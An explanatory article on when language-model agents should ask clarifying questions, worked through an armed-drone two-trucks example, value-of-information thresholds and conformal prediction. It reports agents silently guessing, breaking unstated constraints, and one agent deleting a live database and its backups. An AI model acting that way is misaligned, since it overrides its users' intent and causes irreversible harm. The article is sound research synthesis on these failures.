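# When language-model agents should ask clarifying questions instead of acting

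## What makes an instruction ambiguous, and what an agent can do about it

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, software or a vehicle, so that its output causes actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model, which interprets the available information and proposes actions, working with a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, its instructions and a way to reach the user. Agents of this kind write code, administer servers, guide robot arms and direct drones. People instruct them in ordinary language, which often leaves room for more than one action. The agent then has to ask what the person meant or resolve the ambiguity some other way. Asking takes some of the person's time, but a wrong guess may do much more harm, depending on what the agent controls.

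A kitchen robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a statistical method that makes a robot ask when more than one option remains plausible. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, so a robot with this common knowledge has a fair reason to choose the plastic bowl without asking.

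Common knowledge helps less in a military version of the problem. Suppose an operator orders an armed drone to destroy the truck 500 metres east of an airfield, and the drone's camera shows two trucks there, a short distance apart. The operator meant one of them, but general knowledge about trucks doesn't indicate which. A robot can take a bowl back out of a microwave, but a drone can't undo a strike that destroys a truck and kills anyone inside. Real systems have received orders of this form. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots*, an article about the US defence company Scout AI, quotes the command "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation" from a public demonstration. In January, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a $100 million prize challenge for an orchestrator, software that turns a commander's plain-language order into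 tasks for several uncrewed vehicles.

### Ambiguity depends on the scene

Philosophers of language would hesitate to call the truck order ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines a word or sentence as ambiguous, in the strict sense, when it has more than one meaning, as "bat" does. "Jane's sister will come to visit" has one clear meaning even if Jane has three sisters, but it doesn't specify which sister. In the same way, "the truck" doesn't specify which truck. Vagueness differs from both because a vague word has borderline cases. For example, some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

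These distinctions matter for logic, but a drone flying over two trucks has the same difficulty whether or not the word "truck" has a second meaning. People who build agents have therefore adopted a looser and more practical test. In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) judge the instruction and the scene together. They call an instruction unambiguous only if it picks out a single target, or a fixed set of targets, and its verb has no conflicting interpretations. By this test, "the cup" is ambiguous in a room with four cups but not in a room with one. An order that is clear when the operator gives it can therefore become ambiguous if a second truck pulls in.

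An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions. A request for "the screwdriver" from a drawer that holds two identical ones has two readings, but it isn't ambiguous in this sense because either screwdriver will do.

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to act correctly. The truck order is also underspecified, since it lacks the detail that would tell the trucks apart, and in practice the two ideas overlap. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks with information removed, calls an instruction ambiguous if each reading leads to a different but potentially complete answer, and underspecified if the agent cannot succeed without the missing information. The difference also affects how the agent can ask for help. If it has two candidates, it can ask the operator which one is meant, but if it has none, it has to notice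 the gap first and then ask an open-ended question.

### Kinds of unclear instruction

The two trucks are a case of an unclear referent, because the agent cannot tell which object the words refer to. Ding and colleagues find several causes. A bare class name ("the chair") may fit several objects, a relative adjective ("the large chair") may still fit more than one of them, and the meaning of "to the left of" depends on the speaker's viewpoint. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used phrases such as "the old one" and "the stale config" to make the target of a command uncertain in server work. A verb can also be ambiguous when the object is clear. "Deal with the cup" could mean set it upright, move it or throw it away.

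Ding and colleagues collected about 22,000 instructions for indoor scenes and kept only those on which three annotators agreed. They found that 46 percent of the ambiguous instructions were ambiguous because they named a class of object and several objects in the scene matched. This figure should not be taken as a measure of how people talk, because a language model was asked to write many of the ambiguous instructions to fit particular types of ambiguity, and requiring unanimity removed the instructions whose clarity people disagree about.

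An instruction can also be vague about quantity or scope. An order to destroy "the vehicles near the airfield" leaves open how near they must be and whether a parked tractor counts. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the question "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which someone could answer with a continent, a front or a single battle. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a paper on underspecified questions, treats such cases as a separate category because the general meaning is clear and only the perspective or level of detail varies. Models may be worse at spotting this kind of ambiguity. When Su and Cardie compared the reasons people and models gave for judging a question ambiguous, almost all the models cited shared names more often than people did, and scope much less often. This is only weak evidence, because the models were of the GPT-4.1 and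 Claude 3.5 generation, now well out of date, and another model sorted their explanations into types.

Some instructions leave out information the agent needs. In an example from *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a rescue drone is told to "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person" but not where the medicine is. A model can hide such a gap by filling in a likely value. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash filled one gap with "2020" and did not mention any uncertainty. The model also went ahead with an instruction whose broken grammar was a sign that something was missing.

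When information is contradictory, no reading fits all of it. Suppose the order describes a truck east of the airfield but gives coordinates west of it. Listing candidates will not help, because each conflicts with part of the order. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer from the source text, treats contradiction separately from ambiguity. One of its patterns pairs a forecast that the temperature may reach 30°C with a conflicting statement of certainty.

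The hardest kind of ambiguity to catch is an unstated constraint. Suppose an operator wants a truck destroyed and the fuel depot beside it left alone, but mentions only the truck. The order has one obvious reading, so nothing prompts the agent to ask a question. Huang and colleagues tested how agents handle unclear instructions in office and command-line work. They wrote complete instructions for 48 tasks, then made versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. In one scheduling task, they removed a rule about which material the agent was allowed to open. They ran five models in four harnesses on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

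Unclear goals lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with the complete version. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points, as agents finished the task while breaking the rules. Huang and colleagues held the agents to rules that some of them had never seen, which is harsh on the agents but fair to the user, who has to live with the result either way. The figure for unclear goals needs caution because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly paused to ask was counted as not finishing. In all three areas, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did.

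### Uncertainty about the person, the world and the model

Even a well-worded order can leave an agent uncertain about what the person wants, about the world, or about its own skill. With a drone, for example, it may be unclear which truck the operator wants, or whether the shape under the tarpaulin is a truck at all. Even when the picture is sharp and the order precise, the model may misjudge the distance or confuse a truck with a bus.

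Researchers classify the sources of uncertainty slightly differently. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate what the user wants from what the model predicts. Fang and colleagues separate ambiguity in a drone command from the limits of what the drone can perceive. Quartey (2026), in the robotics dissertation *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, adds remedies. The robot asks for clarification when intent is unclear, observes when effects are uncertain, and uses another skill when the plan cannot work. A single confidence score doesn't show which remedy the robot needs.

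Asking the operator works for questions of intent because the operator knows the answer, assuming theirs is the intent that counts. In an army, someone else may have issued the order. Asking "Is that a truck?" is less reliable because the operator may be looking at the same blurred video as the model, or a worse copy. A reply of "yes" then adds confidence but no evidence. Such questions are sensible when the person knows the ground better than the camera shows it. For example, the drone that Fang and colleagues built asks its human partner whether it can fly past a fire or through smoke, and plans its route based on the replies. However, the planner treats the replies as correct, so it offers no protection when the person is guessing too.

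Asking helps least when the problem is the model's lack of skill. An operator might answer "the northern one," but that doesn't help a model that cannot tell north from south in the image. The same weakness also affects the decision to ask. Ding and colleagues point out that a model may be highly confident about an objectively ambiguous instruction and hesitant about a clear one. A model that asks when its confidence is low will therefore ask about some clear instructions and fail to ask about some ambiguous ones.

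Resolving one source of uncertainty can also resolve another. If a closer look shows that one of the two trucks is a trailer, the operator's intent is no longer in doubt, and the agent doesn't need to ask.

### Ask, guess, declare, look or stop

The most direct response to an ambiguous instruction is to ask a person a clarifying question, which is one whose answer would change what the agent does next. For example, a drone told to hit a truck could ask, "There are two trucks at that position, one with a canvas cover and one without. Which do you mean?" "Shall I proceed?" would not be a clarifying question, because a yes would still let the drone hit either truck.

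An agent guesses silently when it acts on one reading of an instruction without telling the user that others were possible. *AgentAbstain* describes five cases built around verbs such as "finalize", whose possible meanings call for different operations. No model told the user about the ambiguity in any of these cases. Some models happened to take the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck", and a check of the outcome alone would have scored this as good judgement.

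An agent can also act and state its assumption: "I took 'the report' to mean the March version." This is often the best option for work that someone can undo, because the person only has to step in when the assumption is wrong. After a military strike, stating the assumption comes too late to prevent a mistake, so it is more useful to state it beforehand. Scout AI (2026) describes its Fury orchestrator as submitting a plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out. If an order to strike "the truck" could refer to either of two trucks, approval resolves the ambiguity only if the plan shows that there are two.

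Looking for more information uses the agent's resources instead of the person's attention. The drone can make another pass, and a coding agent can read the configuration file. Fang and colleagues give their drone tools for comparing the size and distance of candidate objects, as well as the option of asking. But searching cannot recover a fact that only the user knows. When Huang and colleagues made the context of a task unclear, agents used on average 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and succeeded no more often. The researchers think much of that effort may have gone into finding and comparing possible data sources.

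Finally, the agent can stop. Ji and colleagues count clarification, refusal and deferment among the ways an agent may end a run without acting. Stopping makes sense when the stakes are high and nobody is there to answer. But it leaves undone a task the operator presumably had a reason to request, such as getting rid of the truck.

People often guess what an unclear instruction means instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at dialogues in which people told one another where to put blocks, and found only one case where a certain kind of unclear reference was soon followed by a clarifying question about it. The speakers often seemed to be vague for the sake of brevity, and their partners acted on what they presumed was meant. Guessing is reasonable with blocks because a mistake takes seconds to fix.

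### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent under-asks when it acts without asking even though the possible readings of an instruction differ in ways that matter. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on 69 families of server and software-maintenance tasks, with confirmation prompts switched off. They kept each task the same and varied only how clearly the instruction stated the action, its target and the scope of its effects. Depending on the agent, 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. Nearly all the instructions were unclear by design, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. As an example of real damage, they cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups.

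An agent can also fail less dramatically, by asking for information it doesn't need. In one *AgentAbstain* case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 asked for the customer's account ID even though it already had the order number it needed. According to Fang and colleagues, such questions take up attention and interrupt work. The same model also did not reliably refrain from acting when instructions were ambiguous, so training it to ask more or less across the board would have made one of these faults worse.

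Needless questions can also make people read the useful ones less carefully. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic used the figure to argue for a mode with fewer prompts. The approved requests may have been fine, but someone who nearly always clicks yes has little reason to read the next prompt closely. An operator who has spent an hour confirming routes and altitudes may answer the question about the two trucks without reading it carefully.

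## Weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

According to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, an agent should ask a question when the benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

The usual measure of that worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Take the payoff the agent could expect if it learned the right reading before acting, then subtract the expected payoff of the best action it could choose without knowing. With a for the action, r for the reading, U for the payoff and E for the average over readings, weighted by their probabilities:

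EVPI = E[max over a of U(a, r)] − max over a of E[U(a, r)]

The agent picks the best action for each reading separately in the first term, but has to pick a single action for every reading in the second. The difference is never negative, because an agent that has heard the answer can still do what it would have done without asking. It is zero when the same action is best under every reading. For example, an agent sent to fetch a screwdriver doesn't need to ask which of two identical ones to bring.

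Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" set out how to calculate what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek applied the method to dialogue systems in 1999. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) notes that an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations. Most later systems therefore look only one question ahead. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's decision to seek clarification as a special case of Howard's problem, and adds that a question's value can fall as a task goes on.

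### The two trucks in numbers

Suppose again that an operator orders a drone to destroy a truck and the camera shows two. The payoffs are invented to show how the rule works. Destroying the right truck is worth +1, destroying the wrong one −L, and holding fire 0. Asking a question subtracts c from the payoff, set at 0.1 for the operator's time and the delay. The agent assigns probability p to the more likely reading, and we assume for now that the operator always answers correctly.

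Striking the likelier truck at once has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)L. Asking, then striking the truck the operator names, has a payoff of 1 − c. Striking at once is therefore at least as good as asking when

p ≥ 1 − c/(1 + L)

If a wrong strike is as bad as a right one is good (L = 1), the threshold is 0.95. An agent that is 80 percent sure expects 0.6 from striking and 0.9 from asking, so it should ask. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a right one is good (L = 99), the threshold rises to 0.999, and the same agent expects −19 from striking.

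| Harm of a wrong strike (L) | Strike without asking if p is at least | If nobody can answer, strike if p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

The first threshold depends only on the ratio of c to 1 + L. A designer who wants fewer interruptions can raise the penalty for a question or lower the penalty for a wrong strike, and the drone will behave the same way in either case. With L = 99, raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.995. At the threshold, the drone then hits the wrong truck five times in a thousand instead of once.

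People loosely follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 people how likely they would be to ask or act in imagined situations. In a low-stakes situation, a friend wanted a pot from one of several closed cabinets. In a high-stakes one, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be worse, but the effect was small, about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Having two options instead of one raised their inclination to ask by about 20 points, and a third option added almost nothing. Their choice to ask seems to have depended mainly on whether they were unsure at all, and only modestly on the stakes.

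### When nobody can answer

If the radio link fails, the agent can only strike or hold. Striking is at least as good as holding when p ≥ L/(1 + L), which is 0.99 for L = 99. The threshold was 0.999 with the link up.

With a working link, an agent that is 99.5 percent sure expects 0.5 from striking and 0.9 from asking, so it asks. Without a link, it can only strike for an expected 0.5 or hold for 0, so it strikes. An agent that only maximises expected payoff therefore acts on weaker evidence when the link is lost, because its best alternative to striking is worse, even though it knows no more about the trucks. This means that anyone who jams the link makes the drone more likely to fire. A military rule can forbid the drone from striking on weaker evidence when the link is lost, whatever the payoffs.

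Part of the trouble is the assumption that holding ends the matter with a payoff of 0. The payoff for holding matters as much as the payoff for a mistake, and it's easier to forget. If the link is likely to come back, the agent can hold and ask later. Suppose the delay lowers the payoff by another 0.2. The threshold for striking is then 1 − 0.3/100, or 0.997, much nearer to the original one. But holding can also be dangerous. If the right truck carries a rocket about to be launched, and holding is worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold for striking without an answer drops to 0.89.

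### When the answer may be wrong

Operators make mistakes too. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) uses the term "expected value of imperfect information" for the value of a measurement that reduces uncertainty without removing it. An operator's answer can be valued the same way. Suppose the answer is right with probability q, whichever truck was meant.

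When the stakes are low (L = 1), asking beats striking at once only if the operator's accuracy q exceeds the agent's confidence p by more than c/(1 + L), which is 0.05. So an agent that is 80 percent sure should not consult an operator who is right 80 percent of the time.

Suppose the stakes are high, with L = 99, and the two trucks look equally likely. Once the operator answers, the agent's confidence in the answer equals the operator's reliability, q. If q is 0.99, striking and holding then have the same payoff, so the answer gains the agent nothing and asking is a net loss. The agent should ask only if q is above 0.991, and otherwise hold without asking.

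An agent with some evidence of its own depends less on the operator. If the drone gives one truck a probability of 0.9, it can strike when the operator confirms that truck and hold when the operator names the other. The drone then strikes the wrong truck only if it and the operator make the same mistake. Asking becomes worthwhile once the operator's accuracy, q, passes about 0.926. At q = 0.95, the answer is worth 0.36, well above the 0.1 penalty for asking.

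This calculation treats the two sources of error as independent, so it overstates the value of an answer from an operator who is watching the same blurred video as the model.

### How agents put the rule into practice

Researchers used the value of information to choose questions before language-model agents existed. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions about a written post. The network scored each question by how much more complete its possible answers would make the post, on average. An agent must also decide whether to ask a question at all.

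Suri and colleagues' SAGE-Agent decides whether to ask by looking at the fields of a tool call, such as the date and destination that a flight-booking tool needs. A filled field counts as 1, an empty field with k possible values counts as 1/k, and an empty field with unlimited possible values counts as close to zero. The agent multiplies these numbers to get the certainty of each candidate call. To score a question, it groups the candidates by the answer each would imply, adds up the highest certainty in each group, and subtracts the highest certainty among all current candidates. If a strike tool has one empty field with two possible targets, a question about the target scores ½ + ½ − ½ = ½. With four possible targets, it scores ¾.

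The agent then deducts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same field. It acts when one tool call is certain enough, when no question scores high enough, or when it has reached its question limit. On ambiguous requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 59.7 percent of SAGE-Agent's tool calls had the right parameters, compared with 55.7 percent for the strongest alternative. SAGE-Agent also asked fewer questions, 1.4 per task compared with 2.6. Suri and colleagues also used certainty as a reward in training, and a small model's accuracy at choosing whether to ask, call a tool, answer directly or decline rose from 36.5 to 65.2 percent.

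These results are good, but they leave out half of the truck problem. The reward is 1 if the call matches the user's intent and 0 if it doesn't, so a wrong call is no worse than no call. In the terms used above, L is zero, so the agent never has a reason to hold. The agent is also penalized only for repeat questions about a field, not for the first one. Even on requests that contained everything it needed, it asked roughly one question per task. The language model decides which fields to leave empty, and if it fills one in with a guess, the calculation treats the guess as certain.

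*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers the stakes when deciding whether to ask. The agent has a language model assign a probability to each thing the user might want and propose several multiple-choice or yes/no questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers, has the model update the probabilities, and estimates how much better the final action would be. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, or acts if none does. In one test, the agent either guessed an animal, for a reward of 1, or diagnosed a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor, for a reward of 10. With the same cost per question, it kept asking for longer about the disease. Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

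Whether an agent should ask also depends on whether the user can correct it after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. The agent asked fewer questions when simulated users could easily correct its answers, as it should, because an easy correction makes L small. In a simulated kitchen, where it had to cook without knowing the user's preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Letting an ordinary model, GPT-5.4-mini, reason for longer didn't consistently improve its answers, and it asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

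All these systems make explicit calculations. Gao, Kang and colleagues avoid them in *Knowing When to Ask: Self-Gated Clarification for Hierarchical Language Agents* (2026), which is not the drone paper with a similar title. At each decision point, their agent rates "ask" on the same scale as the available branches, and asks if that option gets the highest rating. They tested nine language models on classifying goods in a customs tariff with 30,000 nodes, where an early mistake makes the rest of the classification wrong.

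The ratings showed two kinds of question. A question is "mandatory" when no branch looks acceptable, and "opportunistic" when a branch looks good but asking still looks better. The truck numbers fall into the same two cases. With L = 99, the agent needs an answer before it can strike if p is below 0.99. If p is between 0.99 and 0.999, it would be willing to strike but does better to ask. In this second range, the payoff-maximising drone fires if its link fails.

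The share of questions followed by a correct next step rose from 50 to 74 percent as agents moved from mandatory to opportunistic questions, though this doesn't measure whether the final classification was correct. With controlled answers, final accuracy rose by up to 16.2 points, which Gao and colleagues call an upper bound. When they made the answers worse, accuracy fell by 18.8 points, but the agents kept asking in much the same places. Jae Oh Woo, a coauthor, argues in an essay that the method removes the hand-tuned threshold. It does, but the trade-off between interruption and error remains inside a rating that gives no separate figures for p, L or c, so an army that wanted its drones to be more careful about wrong strikes would have no number to change.

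Training can also fail to teach a model this trade-off. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, set up a shopping game in which a model has to work out which item a customer means. It gains 1 for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question, the same numbers as the truck case with L = 1. They point out that a model trained to copy an ideal questioner learns which move to make without learning the move's value. The training counts a needless question and a wrong answer as equal errors, so the model's behaviour doesn't change with the penalty for asking. In their own method, the language model only writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a separately trained component chooses between them by expected reward. This method came closer to the ideal number of questions than two other reinforcement-learning methods.

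### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The truck rule applies to each decision separately. Even at a threshold of 0.999, a fleet that makes 1,000 independent strikes, each with exactly that level of certainty, has a 63 percent chance of destroying at least one wrong truck. If even one such mistake is unacceptable, the agent has to consider the risk across the whole series.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each round, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. It never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor.

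Their negative theorem concerns an agent that asks questions about an ever smaller share of its decisions. In the worst case, such an agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This can happen when the possible situations fall into many compartments, and knowing the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too few questions never asks about most of the compartments and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but there are enough wrong guesses to make a catastrophe almost certain.

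The positive theorem also assumes that a standard learning algorithm could learn from examples how the mentor decides, because the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough. The agent can then do almost as well as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method and occasionally asks a question at random. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action and the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action.

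The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning a high reward. Its "Heaven or Hell" example shows why the agent needs a mentor. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell them apart before choosing.

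The positive result is encouraging for asking in general, but it is less useful for a drone with an ambiguous order. One reason is that the bound on how often the agent asks shrinks very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as many decisions when one number is enough, and more than four trillion times as many when it takes ten, even ignoring a factor that makes it slower still. The algorithm may do better in practice than its guarantee, but nobody could rely on that in advance.

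A more basic limit is that the theorems assume the mentor follows a fixed policy, so that the right action depends on what the agent observes. They also assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. An ambiguous order can break both assumptions. Two operators can give the same order about the same two trucks and each mean a different truck. Past answers do not settle what this operator means today, so the agent may have to keep asking however much experience it has.

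### Where the numbers come from

The rule depends on an accurate probability, which in most of these systems comes from the language model. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 but is right in only 95 percent of such cases. With L = 99, it strikes without asking and loses 4 points per order on average, when asking would have gained it 0.9. Checking the model's accuracy is slow, because a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive cases without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, and those cases have to resemble the ones the drone will meet.

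Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities matched how often the models were right reasonably well for guessing animals, but less well for medical diagnosis, where the reward was ten times as large. Their method also did worse than simpler ones when the penalty for each question was high. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.2 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not, on average, lose by asking questions, so the method probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may judge their own uncertainty better, but a threshold of 0.999 leaves very little room for error.

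L is a judgement about how bad an outcome is, so improving the model will not supply it. Dong and colleagues set their stakes at 1 and 10 by hand, which is fine for an experiment. For the trucks, L = 99 means that 99 correct strikes make up for one wrong one, and a commander, a lawyer and the driver of the second truck are unlikely to agree on that. Questions also burden the operator, who notices each one, while a mistake harms the people in the wrong truck, who have no say in the settings.

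An acceptable error rate implies a judgment about how bad a wrong strike is, even if the designer chose the rate to avoid making that judgment. Suppose a right strike scores 1 and each question subtracts 0.1. A rule that lets a drone strike without asking once it is 99 percent sure then implies that a wrong strike is only nine times as bad as a right one is good.

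## How conformal prediction makes a robot ask for help

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues built around the two-bowl problem, lets the user choose what share of tasks the robot may get wrong, then uses a collection of past cases to determine when the robot has to ask for help. Princeton University's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example of a surgical robot, which a user would allow far fewer errors than a robot that tidies a living room.

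Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", in November 2023. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two earlier robot planners that used language models. SayCan chose actions that were both relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed in the current scene, but it did not ask what the user meant. Inner Monologue added feedback from the environment, but it asked the user for clarification only with the help of carefully written prompts.

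KnowNo added conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. A statistical method suits this problem because no program can confirm the robot's interpretation of an instruction, such as which of two trucks an operator had in mind. By contrast, a separate program can confirm that a plan for stacking blocks follows the rules and reaches the goal, as Samani and Atkeson point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026).

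### From an instruction to a menu

KnowNo first prompts the language model with a list of the objects in view, the user's instruction, and a few examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. KnowNo then adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.

One prompt in Ren and colleagues' paper shows why the fifth option matters. The robot stands at a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the user says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model's four options are to pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. If the user wants the middle drawer, the right answer is the fifth option, because none of the four mentions that drawer.

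A second prompt shows the model the menu and asks for the letter of the correct option. KnowNo then uses the model's probability for each of the five letters as that option's score.

Having the model choose a letter from a menu avoids two problems with scoring sentences directly. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer sentence tends to score lower whatever it means. Two sentences can also describe the same action, such as opening the top drawer and putting the sponge in it, and the probability is then split between them. Each letter on the menu is a single token and stands for a different action.

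Ren and colleagues compared menu scores with sentence scores in simulated scenes, holding the permitted error rate at 15 percent. When the instructions used unusual names for objects, the robot asked for help in 18 percent of scenes with menu scores and 32 percent with sentence scores. When the instructions were vague about numbers, which made the options vary most in length, it asked in 79 percent with menu scores and 100 percent with sentence scores. Correcting the sentence scores for length didn't help, so the menu seems to produce better scores for some reason beyond length.

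### Setting the threshold

KnowNo uses a calibration set, a collection of N past cases in which someone has marked the right option, to measure how far to trust the scores. For each case it calculates a nonconformity score,

s = 1 − f(x, y)

where x is the situation with its menu, y is the right option, and f(x, y) is the probability that the model gave to that option. A high s means that the model gave the right option little probability.

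KnowNo then sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error level that the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. In statistical terms this value, written q̂, is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N quantile of the scores. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that the model scores at 1 − q̂ or higher:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}

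C(x) is the prediction set. Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(the right option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot shows them to a person as a list or as a question such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" The person chooses the right option, or stops the robot if that option is missing. If the person chooses "an option not listed here", they tell the robot what to do instead.

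If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the option it chooses, the task fails only when the set is missing the right option. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set includes the right option in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases, so the robot succeeds at least that often.

### Three orders to a drone

Suppose a drone's designers have 19 past orders with known right answers and accept an error level of 0.10. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 nonconformity scores, because ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18. This is the second-largest score, and it comes from the order where the model gave the right option its second-lowest probability.

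Suppose the three lowest probabilities the model gave to a correct option were 0.06, 0.22 and 0.31. Their nonconformity scores are 0.94, 0.78 and 0.69, so q̂ is 0.78 and the drone keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.22. The camera now shows two trucks, one with a canvas cover and one open, and three different orders arrive.

| Order | Covered truck | Open truck | Other three options, total | What the drone does |
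|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the truck" | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 | Keeps two options and asks |
| "Destroy the truck with the canvas cover" | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Keeps one option and strikes the right truck |
| "Destroy the supply truck" (the operator means the open one) | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Keeps one option and strikes the wrong truck |

In the third case the drone is confident but wrong. The model gives the covered truck a probability of 0.83, but the operator means the open one with crates in the back. The open truck's probability of 0.09 is too low to keep it in the set, so the drone doesn't ask. With the payoffs used earlier and L = 99, it would have asked, because 0.83 is far below the 0.999 needed to act. Here the designers have accepted that the set will omit the right option in up to one case in ten, as it does in this case.

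More cases of this kind in the calibration set would have prevented the mistake. If the right option in the second-worst past order had had a probability of only 0.09, the threshold would have dropped to 0.09, the open truck would have stayed in the set, and the drone would have asked. A stricter error level has the same effect. With ε = 0.05, the position is 19, so the worst past case sets the threshold at 0.06. The drone then asks about the supply truck but still acts on the order that mentions the canvas cover.

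Nineteen calibration cases are too few for any stricter limit on misses. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives position 20 in a list of 19, so the drone has to keep every option and ask every time. A designer who accepts only one miss in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration cases before the drone can act alone.

An option can stay in the set with a score as low as 0.22 because the threshold only decides which options the drone may discard. The drone acts without asking for help when one option remains, so it may act on a weak favourite. If one option scores 0.30 and the other four score 0.175 each, the drone keeps only the first and acts on it, although by its own scores that option is more likely wrong than right. The guarantee is about how often the set contains the right option across all cases, so it doesn't rule out a poor decision in a case like this.

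The error level ε also limits only the combined rate of two very different failures, both of which occur when the right truck isn't among the surviving options. If several options survive, the operator sees that the right truck is missing and calls off the strike, which leaves the task undone but hurts nobody. If only one option survives, the drone destroys the wrong truck.

### Why a poor model doesn't break the guarantee

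The proof needs only a fact about ranks, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in a few lines. Take the 19 past orders and the new one, and imagine sorting all 20 by their nonconformity scores. If the new order comes from the same source as the old ones, nothing marks it out, and it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. The chance that it lands in one of the first 18 is 18/20, or 90 percent. Whenever it does, its score is no higher than the threshold score q̂, and so the right option is in the set. For any N, the same argument gives

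P(s_new ≤ q̂) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

This also explains the N + 1 in the formula, since the new case takes a place in the ranking too.

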